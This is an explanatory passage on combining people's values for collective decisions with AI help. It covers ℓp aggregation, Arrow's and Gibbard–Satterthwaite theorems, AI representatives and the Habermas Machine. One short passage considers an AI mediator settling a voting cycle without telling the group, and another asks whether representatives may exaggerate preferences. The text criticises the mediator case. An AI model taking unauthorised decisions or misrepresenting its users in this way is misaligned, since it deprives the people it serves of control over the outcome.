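In the other case, the "individuals" are 34 countries from the European Values Study, a large survey. Lera-Leri and colleagues used two values, religiosity and permissiveness. They set a country's weight on religiosity equal to the share of its respondents who called religion important, which ranged from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. Everyone else counted as preferring permissiveness. This is crude, and they present it as an illustration of the method, not as a finding about Europe. The table shows the collective weight on religiosity:

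| Influence of each country | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.580 |
| In proportion to population | 0.444 | 0.495 | 0.521 | 0.580 |

If countries count equally, religiosity is ahead at every setting. If they count by population, permissiveness is ahead at p = 1 and p = 2, because large countries such as Germany, France and the United Kingdom favour it. At p = ∞, population makes no difference, since the influence wᵢ drops out of the formula. The result, 0.58, is halfway between Georgia and Czechia, and the other 32 countries have no effect on it.

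With equal influence, religiosity leads at p = 1 only because of how the program resolved a tie. Seventeen countries have weights below 0.5 and 17 have weights above it, so every weight between Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51 has the same total distance to the countries' weights. The program could just as well have returned a slight preference for permissiveness.

The survey also asked whether same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples. On a scale from −1 to 1, the collective judgement of religious respondents at p = 1 was −0.288 when countries had equal influence and 0.007 when they were weighted by population. The sign of the "European" view therefore depended on whether countries or people counted equally, which is again a question of standing.

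Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to calculate the result for many values of p and plot how far each result is from the utilitarian and egalitarian extremes. The halfway point was at about p = 3 in the Frisian data and between 2 and 3 in the European data. The halfway point can also differ between the two parts of a value system. In their earlier analysis of the European data by population, the result at p = 2.5 was closer to the egalitarian extreme for judgements and to the utilitarian one for preferences.

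The plots are useful because they show that a given p has no fixed ethical meaning. But a council that follows this advice sees the results before it chooses p, and could choose the setting that gives the answer it wants. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) notes more generally that choosing an aggregation method is itself a value-laden step that can benefit some stakeholders over others. The council could avoid suspicion by committing to a setting in advance and also publishing the results for the others. If all the settings favour the same option, the choice of p doesn't affect the decision.

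### Several groups instead of one compromise

A single compromise may not represent anyone. In the five-citizen example, the egalitarian weight of 0.5 is at least 0.2 away from every citizen's own weight. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* describes a method that divides people into groups and finds a separate compromise for each group.

Every participant has an agent, which holds that person's value system and two limits. One limit is for the weights and the other for the value-option matrix, and both are meant to state how far an agreement may be from the participant's own position. The agents then go through these steps:

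1. Two agents form a link if their value systems are closer together than the stricter agent's limits allow.
2. Each agent moves its position a little towards those of the agents it is linked to, while a second force pulls it back towards its participant's original position.
3. The agents check their links again. They drop those that are now too long and add new ones where positions have moved close enough together.
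4. They repeat this until all agents that are still connected share one position, which becomes their group's value system.

The second force gets weaker over time, which allows the agents in a group to agree. It is also stronger for values that the participant considers important. The loss of utility from a change in weights is

Σⱼ ( (ωⱼ − ωᵢⱼ) / (1 − ωᵢⱼ) )²

where ωᵢⱼ is the weight that participant i gives to value j, and ωⱼ is the group's weight. The denominator shrinks as ωᵢⱼ approaches 1, so the same change costs more to someone who cares almost exclusively about one value.

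This gives people with lopsided priorities a lot of power. If all five citizens formed one group, those at 0.9 and 0.1 would each have nearly four times as much influence as a citizen at 0.8, and nearly eight times as much as the one at 0.7. By my calculation from the formula, the group's weight would be about 0.57, and plan B would win although only one citizen prefers it. With stricter limits, the first four would form a group at about 0.85 and the fifth would stay separate at 0.1.

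The limits are the most attractive part of the method, because they let a participant refuse a bad compromise, but the published procedure doesn't fully guarantee this. In step 3, the agents compare their current positions only with each other, so a series of small moves could take an agent further from its participant's original view than the limit was meant to allow. A final check against each participant's original position would fix this.

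### How many groups?

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* tests the method on the estimated value systems of 876 Frisian participants and on the European countries. Nobody asked the participants how much they were willing to concede. Everyone received the same limits, based on the distances between all pairs of participants:

| Limits | Frisian groups | European groups |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of the distances | 45 | 11 |
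| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | (not run) |

The 45 groups were not 45 camps. Most participants were in one large group, and many of the other groups had a single member. The two European groups at the median limits are easier to interpret. One consists mainly of Eastern European countries together with Italy and Portugal, and the other mainly of Western European countries. (The paper attributes the more favourable view of divorce and same-sex parents to the more religious group. The country data show the opposite, so the labels have probably been swapped.)

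Participants had higher utility under this method than under Lera-Leri and colleagues' single compromise, but this is only weak evidence for the new method. Dividing participants into more groups almost guarantees a closer fit, and a participant alone in a group has a perfect fit. The comparison also uses the utility function that the new method was built to maximise, while the older method minimises a different distance.

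The paper favours the division into eight groups, which kept most of the gain in utility with far fewer groups than 45. It then ranks the six policy options by each group's value system. Every option comes first in at least one group, sometimes in a tie. Becoming the energy supplier of the Netherlands comes first in three groups, once in a four-way tie, although it was the least popular option in the consultation. This may be because those groups are very small, or because the estimated value systems are a poor guide to what their members want. A council could find out by comparing each group's ranking with the points its members gave.

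Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, try to measure when dividing people into more groups stops being worthwhile. They score each division by how well each group's value system fits its members' choices and by how different the two most similar groups are. They used data from 388 Swiss rail travellers, who each chose between two routes nine times. A single value system based on time, cost and comfort fitted 80.7% of a traveller's choices on average. Two systems fitted 81.5% and three fitted 84.5%. Adding more groups kept improving the fit but made the groups harder to tell apart.

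Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' combined score was best for two groups, but they preferred three because two hardly improved on one. A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), changes the formula to give priority to fit. A score can make this judgement more explicit, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give a closer fit.

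In the three groups, about 262 travellers mainly wanted comfort, 88 wanted speed and 38 wanted low cost. Business trips were more than twice as common in the speed group as in the whole sample, and shopping trips were nearly twice as common in the low-cost group. The same person might value speed on Monday, when an employer pays, and low cost on Saturday. Groups like these may partly reflect people's circumstances, so a council would be reading too much into them if it treated them as fixed moral communities.

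### Choosing among the groups

Groups are most useful when a council can give each one a different policy. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* suggests separate policies for different parts of the municipality if members of a group tend to live near each other. For residents' own solar projects, one village could generate its own power while the next leaves the job to the municipality, but a rule about turbines in the IJsselmeer could not vary by village.

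Where only one policy is possible, the council has to combine the groups, so it faces the original problem again. Lera-Leri and colleagues propose, as future work, finding a compromise within each community and then merging the communities. The council would still have to choose how much each community counts. If it averages the group of four at 0.85 and the single citizen at 0.1 as equals, the collective weight is about 0.48 and plan B wins. If it counts them by size, the collective weight is about 0.70 and plan A wins.

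Still, the intermediate step of grouping people is useful, though more for describing a disagreement than for settling it. A council that sees only an average of 0.66 may think that its citizens broadly agree on a moderate position. If it sees one group at 0.85 and one person at 0.1, it can see the dissent and ask whether changing plan A would meet that person's main objection.

### Matching the method to the purpose

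*Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) offers guidelines for choosing a method of combining value estimates. Its main example is participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Turnout is usually low (about 6.5% of residents in Paris in 2023), and richer people tend to be over-represented. The paper therefore suggests that the city consider the estimated values of the whole population alongside the votes.

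| Situation | What they recommend |
|---|---|
| High and representative turnout | p = 1 |
| A decision that matters greatly to a minority, such as replacing stairs with ramps | p = ∞ |
| Turnout skewed towards richer residents | A setting between the two |
| People understand a value in slightly different ways | Combine their interpretations as well as their priorities |
| People understand a value in opposite ways | Agree on definitions first, or form groups |
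| A small municipality that wants a cheap, workable result | A general method, such as Lera-Leri and colleagues' |
| A decision with serious consequences | A method designed for that decision |
| Too little data to estimate people's values | A citizens' panel that discusses and drafts shared values |

The advice on p is the least convincing part. Setting p = ∞ favours people with extreme values, who aren't necessarily the people with the most at stake. A wheelchair user whose priorities are close to the average would gain nothing from it, while a resident who opposes almost all public spending might gain a great deal. A more direct approach would be to set a guaranteed minimum for building accessibility, or to give more influence to people who need ramps.

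An intermediate p is also a flawed way to correct for turnout, because it helps poorer residents only if their values are far from everyone else's. Adjusting the influence wᵢ is a better correction. If poorer residents make up 40% of the population but only 20% of the participants, the council can give those participants 40% of the total influence, whatever their values are. This works at any finite p, but not at p = ∞, where influence has no effect.

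The advice on meanings is more useful. Abia Alonso and colleagues' example is security, which some people associate with gun control and others with owning a gun. Averaging the two interpretations might produce one that nobody holds. They suggest replacing the value with two clearer ones, public security and personal security, so that people can disagree about priorities while using the same terms. In Súdwest-Fryslân, "landscape" could become "keep most of the countryside free of turbines" and "avoid large clusters of turbines". Residents who cited the landscape in favour of a few large sites would no longer appear to agree with those who cited it against them.

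For decisions with serious consequences, Abia Alonso and colleagues propose a principle called *minimal decision divergence*, which measures the distance between two value systems by how different the resulting decisions are. In the five-citizen example, weights of 0.62 and 0.66 are almost equal but lead to different plans, while 0.66 and 0.9 are far apart but both lead to plan A. A collective weight above 0.64 gives a different plan from the one that one citizen's values would give, and a weight below 0.64 does so for four citizens. The council therefore minimises total disagreement by choosing a weight above 0.64, which leads to plan A.

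With only two plans, this is a majority vote, which the council could have held without estimating anyone's values. The principle becomes more useful when a collective value system has to guide many later decisions that people cannot vote on one by one. But the council must then know in advance what kinds of decisions those will be and have some way to predict what each participant's values would imply for them. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* gives the principle as the reason for its limits, but those limits apply to weights and matrices, so they can separate people who want the same policy and group people who want different ones.

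## What can no method of combining values guarantee?

Every way of combining values has some defect. Averaging lets people gain influence by exaggerating, and a midpoint depends only on the two most extreme participants. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, shows that there are limits to how far any formula can avoid defects. These limits apply even if an AI agent knows everybody's views perfectly, so a more capable agent cannot get around them.

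### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three residents rank three values as follows:

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Landscape | Cost-effectiveness | Self-determination |
| Douwe | Cost-effectiveness | Self-determination | Landscape |
| Femke | Self-determination | Landscape | Cost-effectiveness |

An agent compares the values two at a time and follows the majority. Anna and Femke put landscape above cost-effectiveness, Anna and Douwe put cost-effectiveness above self-determination, and Douwe and Femke put self-determination above landscape. Each resident's own ranking is coherent, but the majorities form a cycle, so no value beats both of the others. If the agent eliminates the loser of each comparison, the order of comparisons decides the result. Self-determination wins if the agent first compares landscape with cost-effectiveness, and landscape wins if it first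 compares cost-effectiveness with self-determination.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one could meet five conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Ordering.** The result is always a complete ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
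- **Weak Pareto principle.** If everyone ranks one value above another, so does the collective ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective order of two values depends only on how each person orders those two.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others think.

Arrow proved that when two or more people rank three or more alternatives, no rule meets all five conditions. With only two alternatives, majority voting meets all five. Arrow was writing about preferences between policies or states of society, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that his result also applies to conflicting rankings of values.

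Majority comparison fails only the ordering condition. Most methods in use fail independence instead. One of these is averaging rank positions, which is the p = 2 version of ℓp-regression and amounts to a voting method called the Borda count. Suppose Anna now ranks four values in the order landscape, cost-effectiveness, leadership, cooperation, while Douwe and Femke both rank them cost-effectiveness, landscape, leadership, cooperation. Cost-effectiveness comes first with an average position of 1.33, ahead of landscape at 1.67. If Anna moves cost-effectiveness to the bottom of her list, its average position becomes 2 and landscape comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two matters more.

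Changing the list of values can have the same effect. If the organisers then delete leadership and cooperation, which nobody ranked first, cost-effectiveness moves back ahead of landscape. The researchers who worked on the Frisian data cut 18 values to five, so a different cut might have changed the order of the values they kept.

Arrow's theorem doesn't show how often such problems arise. If all rankings were equally likely, cycles would become more common as the numbers of people and alternatives grew. But real opinions follow patterns, and even small departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer.

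### The price of using weights

Arrow allowed only rankings as inputs. If people instead give each value a numerical weight, a method can satisfy all five conditions, reworded to fit weights. Averaging the weights never produces a cycle, and the collective order of two values depends only on the weights people give to those two.

The price is that the weights must be comparable between people. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility returns if the numbers express how strongly each person feels about one thing relative to another, but nobody can compare one person's numbers with another's. Imagine two more residents, Hidde and Ilse, whose weights an agent has estimated. The agent can scale each person's weights so that they add up to 1, or so that the top value gets a 1:

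| | Landscape | Cost-effectiveness | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidde, weights add up to 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Ilse, weights add up to 1 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| **Total** | **0.84** | **0.80** | **0.36** |
| Hidde, top value gets 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Ilse, top value gets 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| **Total** | **1.60** | **1.67** | **0.90** |

Landscape wins on the first scale and cost-effectiveness on the second, although the proportions between each person's weights are the same on both.

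Making each person's weights add up to 1, like giving everyone 100 points to divide, is a reasonable rule of political equality, but it doesn't measure how much people care. Someone who lives beside the turbines and someone who has barely thought about them get the same total.

Agents that estimate values from text haven't solved this problem. The evaluators who checked the Delft methods only judged which of two values mattered more to the same resident, not whether a value mattered more to one resident than to another. A language model could apply one scale to everyone's comments, but a resident who calls the landscape "absolutely vital" may just write more emphatically than a neighbour who calls it "quite important".

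Grades have the same difficulty, because they avoid Arrow's impossibility only if people use them in roughly the same way. If residents grade each option from excellent to terrible, ranking the options by their median grade satisfies Arrow's conditions as reworded for grades. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his original theorem had left this possibility out. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), if people's thresholds for each grade may differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility result applies.

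Some rules require less comparison between people than others. Adding up welfare requires comparing people's gains and losses, while protecting the worst-off requires comparing their levels of welfare. Counting the people who fall below an acceptable minimum requires only that the minimum mean the same for everyone. Lehtinen's *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* defends comparisons between people when judging voting methods. A council may reasonably make them too, but it should present them as its own judgement because the agent hasn't measured them.

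### The discursive dilemma

Yes-or-no questions avoid the need to compare how strongly people feel, but they create another problem. Suppose three citizens agree that the municipality should build a solar field if it is both cost-effective and acceptable for the landscape, and not otherwise.

| | Cost-effective? | Acceptable for the landscape? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
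| Second citizen | Yes | No | No |
| Third citizen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

An agent will build the field if it combines the citizens' views on the two conditions and derives the decision from them, but not if it counts the citizens' own decisions. Legal scholars first described this pattern in courts. A majority of judges can find that there was a valid contract, and a majority can find that the defendant's conduct breached it, while a majority finds the defendant not liable.

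In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) call this problem the discursive dilemma and prove that it extends beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee collective answers that are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them if the rule accepts any combination of consistent individual views, treats all people alike and treats all questions alike. Treating questions alike means that the collective answer to each question depends only on people's answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

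Deciding on the conditions first lets the council give reasons. If it officially holds that both conditions are met but still refuses the field, the developer cannot tell what to change, and the next applicant gets no guidance. List and Pettit point out that groups also have to keep their decisions consistent over time. For example, a party that promises lower taxes in January and higher defence spending in June has fewer choices about the rest of the budget in September.

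The argument for counting votes on the decision itself is that counting votes on each condition can impose a decision that nobody wants. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of them doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but every condition has a majority, so counting votes on the conditions would approve it. Somebody also has to choose which questions count as conditions, and people may disagree about that.

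Averages can go wrong in the same way if an agent combines people's priorities separately from their views of the options, as Lera-Leri and colleagues' method does. Suppose one resident cares only about landscape and scores a plan 0 on landscape and 10 on cost. Another cares only about cost and scores it 10 on landscape and 0 on cost. Each resident's overall score is 0, but each criterion has an average weight of 0.5 and an average score of 5, so the collective score is 5. The agent would choose this plan over a second plan that both residents prefer, having scored it 4 on each criterion.

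When residents have stated their views on a single decision, counting those views seems better than combining their values. Combining values is more useful for later decisions that residents cannot vote on. An agent can easily calculate both results and report any conflict. In the solar case, the council could then ask whether a different site would satisfy the second citizen.

### Misreporting to an agent

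If the agent decides on the conditions first, the second citizen can stop the field by claiming that it isn't cost-effective, because that condition then loses its majority. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that opportunities to gain by lying are very hard to remove. Their theorem covers rules that accept every possible combination of rankings, always choose exactly one winner and allow at least three options to win. Under any such rule, either one person dictates the result or somebody can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. Anna did this, in effect, when she moved cost-effectiveness to the bottom of her list.

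A voter who could gain by submitting a false ranking may not be able to work out which one to submit. To find the best one, they need to know roughly what others will submit, and under some rules the calculation can be extremely hard. An AI representative could weaken these obstacles to strategic voting by gathering that information and testing thousands of false rankings.

Some strategic votes are also harmless. In the 2000 US presidential election, supporters of Ralph Nader who voted for Al Gore to stop George W. Bush did prefer Gore to Bush. Lehtinen goes further and argues that strategic voting is beneficial when judged by the total utility it produces.

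An agent that infers preferences doesn't need a ballot, but this doesn't remove the problem. Gibbard's proof covers any fixed procedure that turns people's actions into an outcome, so it also applies when those actions are purchases, comments or conversations with an agent. People can misreport through whatever the agent learns from:

- *Choices.* Residents can give no points to an acceptable option because they fear it will beat their favourite. Misleading an agent that learns from purchases costs more, since they would have to buy something they don't want.
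- *Reasons.* The Delft method that puts motivations over choices can remove values a participant doesn't mention, so a resident who knows this can write only about landscape.
- *Instructions.* A resident who would accept four turbines can tell a representative to reject them all, and experiments with deliberating agents have measured how much instructions change an agent's influence.

Designers therefore have to decide whether a representative may exaggerate its user's preferences. A loyal representative might do so, but if they all exaggerate, the council learns less about what anyone wants.

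### How much people tell their representatives

People can also affect the result by withholding information. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, study this with a mathematical model of two people, Alice and Bob, who each use an AI representative. Each wants a particular point on a single line. A representative starts from the AI's prior, its assumption about what people generally want, and moves towards its user's real position as the user reveals more. Revealing takes effort, and revealing everything would cost infinitely much. Users can withhold information but cannot lie. The decision T is the average of the representatives' expected positions, and Alice chooses how much to reveal, α, to minimise

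L = (θ − T)² + c(α)

where θ is what she wants and c(α) is the cost of her effort. Bob does the same.

Neither Alice nor Bob reveals everything, because that would take infinite effort. People close to the prior may reveal nothing, since the representative is already nearly right about them. Otherwise, if Alice and Bob are on opposite sides of the prior, each reveals more when the other does, to stop the decision from moving away from them. If they are on the same side, each relies partly on the other's effort.

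The cost function from the paper's simulations gives the following results when the prior is 0:

| Alice wants | Bob wants | Alice reveals | Bob reveals | Decision by representatives | Decision if they take part directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | 89% | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 67% | 67% | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 81% | 0% | 1.2 | 2 |

In the second row, Alice and Bob agree completely, yet their representatives settle on something neither wants. In the third row, Bob tells his representative nothing and gets a better result than he would have got in person.

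Chen and colleagues prove that the group's total preference loss, the sum of the squared distances between what people want and what they get, is never lower with representatives than with direct participation. Representatives can still be worthwhile if taking part directly takes a lot of effort, and are more likely to be if the AI is more capable and needs less explanation.

Judging by the model, representatives could fail people who share an unusual view, because each representative may leave it to the others to explain that view. But the comparison with direct participation assumes that people who take part themselves report their values honestly, and they can sometimes gain by not doing so. For example, if Bob reports −3, Alice can get exactly what she wants by reporting 9.

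The model also covers only two people, who care only about the result and their effort. Extended to larger groups, it would predict that people reveal almost nothing. With effort modeled the same way, Alice would tell her representative nothing in a group of 18 or more if nobody else revealed anything. In Súdwest-Fryslân, 876 people wrote reasons although each had less than a thousandth of the influence on the averages, so people evidently have other motives for explaining themselves.

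### Ways around the theorems

A council can avoid both Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem if it knows that people's preferences follow a certain pattern. Suppose residents are choosing the size of the solar field, and each has a favourite size and likes other sizes less the further they are from it. With an odd number of residents, majority comparisons then never produce a cycle, the median resident's favourite wins, and nobody can gain by misreporting. The pattern does not hold if some residents would rather have a large field or none at all than a small one. It is also less plausible for values, since landscape, leadership and cooperation have no natural order.

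*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves a similar result for the discursive dilemma. The dilemma disappears if people can line up in a single row so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. The three citizens in the solar case cannot line up this way.

Deliberation may create such patterns. People need only agree on what the disagreement is about, such as how much countryside to give up, and not on the answer. Evidence from deliberative polls is consistent with this, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls for more research.

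A method could also stop requiring a single, complete answer. With three connected questions, accepting only answers that more than two-thirds of people support guarantees consistency. In the solar case, no answer has that much support, so the council would avoid contradicting itself but would make no decision. A shortlist of acceptable options leaves more room for agreement, but someone still has to choose from it, and people may misreport their views to influence that choice.

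A council can also represent views in proportion to their support, for instance by publishing several collective rankings with the number of residents who support each. Generative social choice applies this idea to written statements. But proportional representation doesn't prevent strategic behaviour.

Finally, the group can give someone authority to settle the matter. List and Pettit suggest limiting this power to cases where a paradox arises and allowing members to appeal. An AI mediator that resolves a cycle while drafting a summary, without telling the group, uses this power though no one granted it. It would be better for the mediator to report the cycle to a group such as the Frisian citizens' forum.

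### Is democratic AI impossible?

Arrow's theorem shows only that no rule meets all five conditions for every possible set of rankings. A rule that occasionally violates independence can still be fair, and some violations are far less serious than others. Some writers on AI draw much stronger conclusions from results of this kind. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, cite their earlier argument that "fair multi-stakeholder alignment in a single system is impossible as such". The political scientist William Riker drew a similar conclusion about democracy from Arrow's theorem in 1982.

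The theorems don't justify leaving the choice of values to an AI company either. A fixed ranking chosen by the company would satisfy all of Arrow's conditions except the Pareto principle, but only because it would ignore people's preferences, even unanimous ones.

Arrow's framework assumes that the same views always produce the same result, but a language model that combines views may not meet even this basic requirement. Libert and colleagues gave nine models three moral dilemmas, such as whether to stop a chemical leak without permission. Rewording a dilemma without changing its content shifted how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. They didn't test how models combine residents' views, but a council could check whether wording affects the result by submitting the same comments several times in different words.

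They also tested whether a model avoids an option when everyone concerned prefers another and the relevant authorities permit it. They chose this test because they think unanimity still holds despite the impossibility results. The test is also sensible for a council's agent, because deciding on the conditions first and averaging priorities separately from scores can both fail it. But unanimity can mislead when it rests on incompatible beliefs. For example, two villages might both support a wind park because each expects the turbines to be built near the other.

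## Can a language model combine people's views into a shared text?

A written proposal that names the site can reveal that two villages support a wind park for incompatible reasons, which a vote count can't. A text can also include conditions, such as the Frisian residents' demand that local people not suffer if the market played a part. Some researchers therefore use language models to combine people's views into statements instead of scores. Nobody has to list values first, and the group gets a position its members can read and dispute.

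*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) adds that ballots leave out options nobody thought of. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, for example, British voters could not choose a middle course, even if more of them would have supported one. A language model can draft such options and predict, from what people have written, how they would rate a new draft. But the group still needs a rule for choosing among the drafts, and the predictions can be wrong.

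### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-known system of this kind. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure for groups of about five people, which takes some 15 minutes per question:

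1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several finalists.
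5. The participants rank the finalists themselves, and the Schulze method picks the winner.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The models draft and select new statements using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The participants rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The Schulze method compares drafts two at a time and uses the size of the majorities to resolve cycles. Suppose nine residents rank three drafts:

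| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |

Seven residents prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A, which makes a cycle. The method gives each chain of victories the strength of its smallest majority. A beats B and B beats C, so A has a chain to C with a strength of six. C's direct victory over A has a strength of only five, so A finishes ahead of C. A also finishes ahead of B, because its direct victory over B has a strength of seven and B's chain to A through C has a strength of five. A therefore wins.

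Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes all the drafts. Arrow's theorem still applies to the rule, so adding or removing a third draft can change which of two others ranks higher.

### What the experiments found

Across their experiments, Tessler and colleagues had 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with people, they formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus, but they weren't professionals, so the machine might not do as well against an experienced mediator. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative. Their ratings didn't differ significantly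 on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

Participants also preferred revised statements to first ones in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have preferred whatever they read last, so in another experiment the machine wrote some revisions without seeing the critiques. Groups ranked these below the revisions that used the critiques.

The discussions left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 points. This score rose by about eight points on average. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In 75 other groups, people only read and rated one another's opinions, and agreement didn't change. The increase in agreement therefore seems to come from a good shared statement, not just from exposure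 to other views. The statement may not need to come from a machine, however, because views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won.

The results for minorities are mixed. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. The researchers measured how close each statement's text was to either side, and estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The critiques gave dissenters more than a proportional share of the text, but participants' own views shifted towards the majority overall. A lone dissenter may fare worse than these averages, since Jarrett and colleagues' mediator tended to disregard outlying critiques.

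In three weekly sessions, 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population discussed nine questions. On five of the questions, views shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't move. The groups may have reached similar conclusions by reasoning, or the same language model may have influenced them all, since such models can be persuasive. The researchers found no significant link between the side a group's statements favoured and the way its members' views moved. This makes a simple political slant a less likely explanation, but a text can also persuade through its choice of arguments.

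### From five people to a thousand

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) consider what it would take to use the machine in public decisions. They start from the political scientist James Fishkin's argument that democratic processes struggle to combine equality, mass participation and thoughtful discussion. They report no new trials, but they acknowledge what the earlier ones left open.

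The machine treats people equally only if it predicts everyone's rankings equally well. When the developers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements. An error in that election can do more damage than a clumsy draft, and language models may be less accurate about people who write in non-standard English. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

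Including more participants is harder. Current models can read thousands of opinions at once, but nobody could easily check whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions includes a view that no participant expressed. A machine designed to win the approval of so many people might also produce short, bland statements. Tessler and colleagues therefore propose splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, then among the ten resulting clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level.

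This would make checking easier, but it could distort the result. If each statement followed the majority below it, a view could prevail with the support of only 216 of the 1,000 people, six at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The machine's compromises would soften this effect. Such an extreme case would be very unlikely if people were assigned to tables at random, but more likely if they were grouped by village.

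The machine doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. Tessler and colleagues suggest that an AI assistant could answer factual questions or help people express themselves beforehand, but warn that one-to-one coaching risks manipulation. A faster mediator also doesn't save participants time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that they must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

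Some critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to be steered towards consensus, and that optimising for it may undermine people's freedom to work out their positions together. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. The Habermas Machine's participants never talk to each other, and its developers accept that this may leave them with less trust and empathy. These objections are strongest if a council treats the machine's statement as the end of the discussion, and weaker if residents meet to argue about it, which is closer to what Tessler and colleagues recommend.

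### Giving minorities a veto

If a majority ranks the same draft first, the Schulze method always picks it, which makes the method an odd choice for finding common ground. Suppose six of ten residents rank first, by a slight margin, a draft that calls the people living near the turbines selfish, while the other four rank it last. It beats every other draft six to four, so it wins.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose a standard called the proportional veto core, which lets groups block statements in proportion to their size. A group T out of n people can block a statement if there is a set S of alternatives that they all prefer to it, and S is large enough:

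share of S among all possible statements > 1 − |T|/n

The four residents are 40% of the group, so they need to prefer more than 60% of the drafts. They prefer 90%, and the insulting draft is out. (The full version adds a small margin, because nobody can examine every possible statement.)

The veto protects groups of every size, but its strength depends on which statements the model tends to write. If 80% of its drafts favoured the turbines, four opponents with identical rankings could block only about half of those drafts. A council would therefore have to make sure residents accept the source of the drafts as fair.

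Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on preferences that ChatGPT made up for imaginary people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of the standard. Statements that a language model wrote specifically to find common ground usually did well, except when the model was poorly matched to the population. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies a fairness rule to each word or piece of a word as the model writes.

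### Polis maps opinions without writing a consensus

The online platform Polis maps people's opinions without drafting a shared text, so it avoids the problem of making one fair. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements. The software places people with similar voting patterns close together on a map, divides them into opinion groups, and shows which statements set each group apart and which ones all the groups support. Taiwan and Australia have used Polis in national policymaking.

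Polis finds statements with support across groups by calculating a *group-aware consensus* score. For each group, it estimates the chance that a random member agrees with a statement, then multiplies these chances together. Suppose one group has 700 members and another has 300. If 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has 75% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A statement that 75% of each group supports has the same overall support but scores 0.56.

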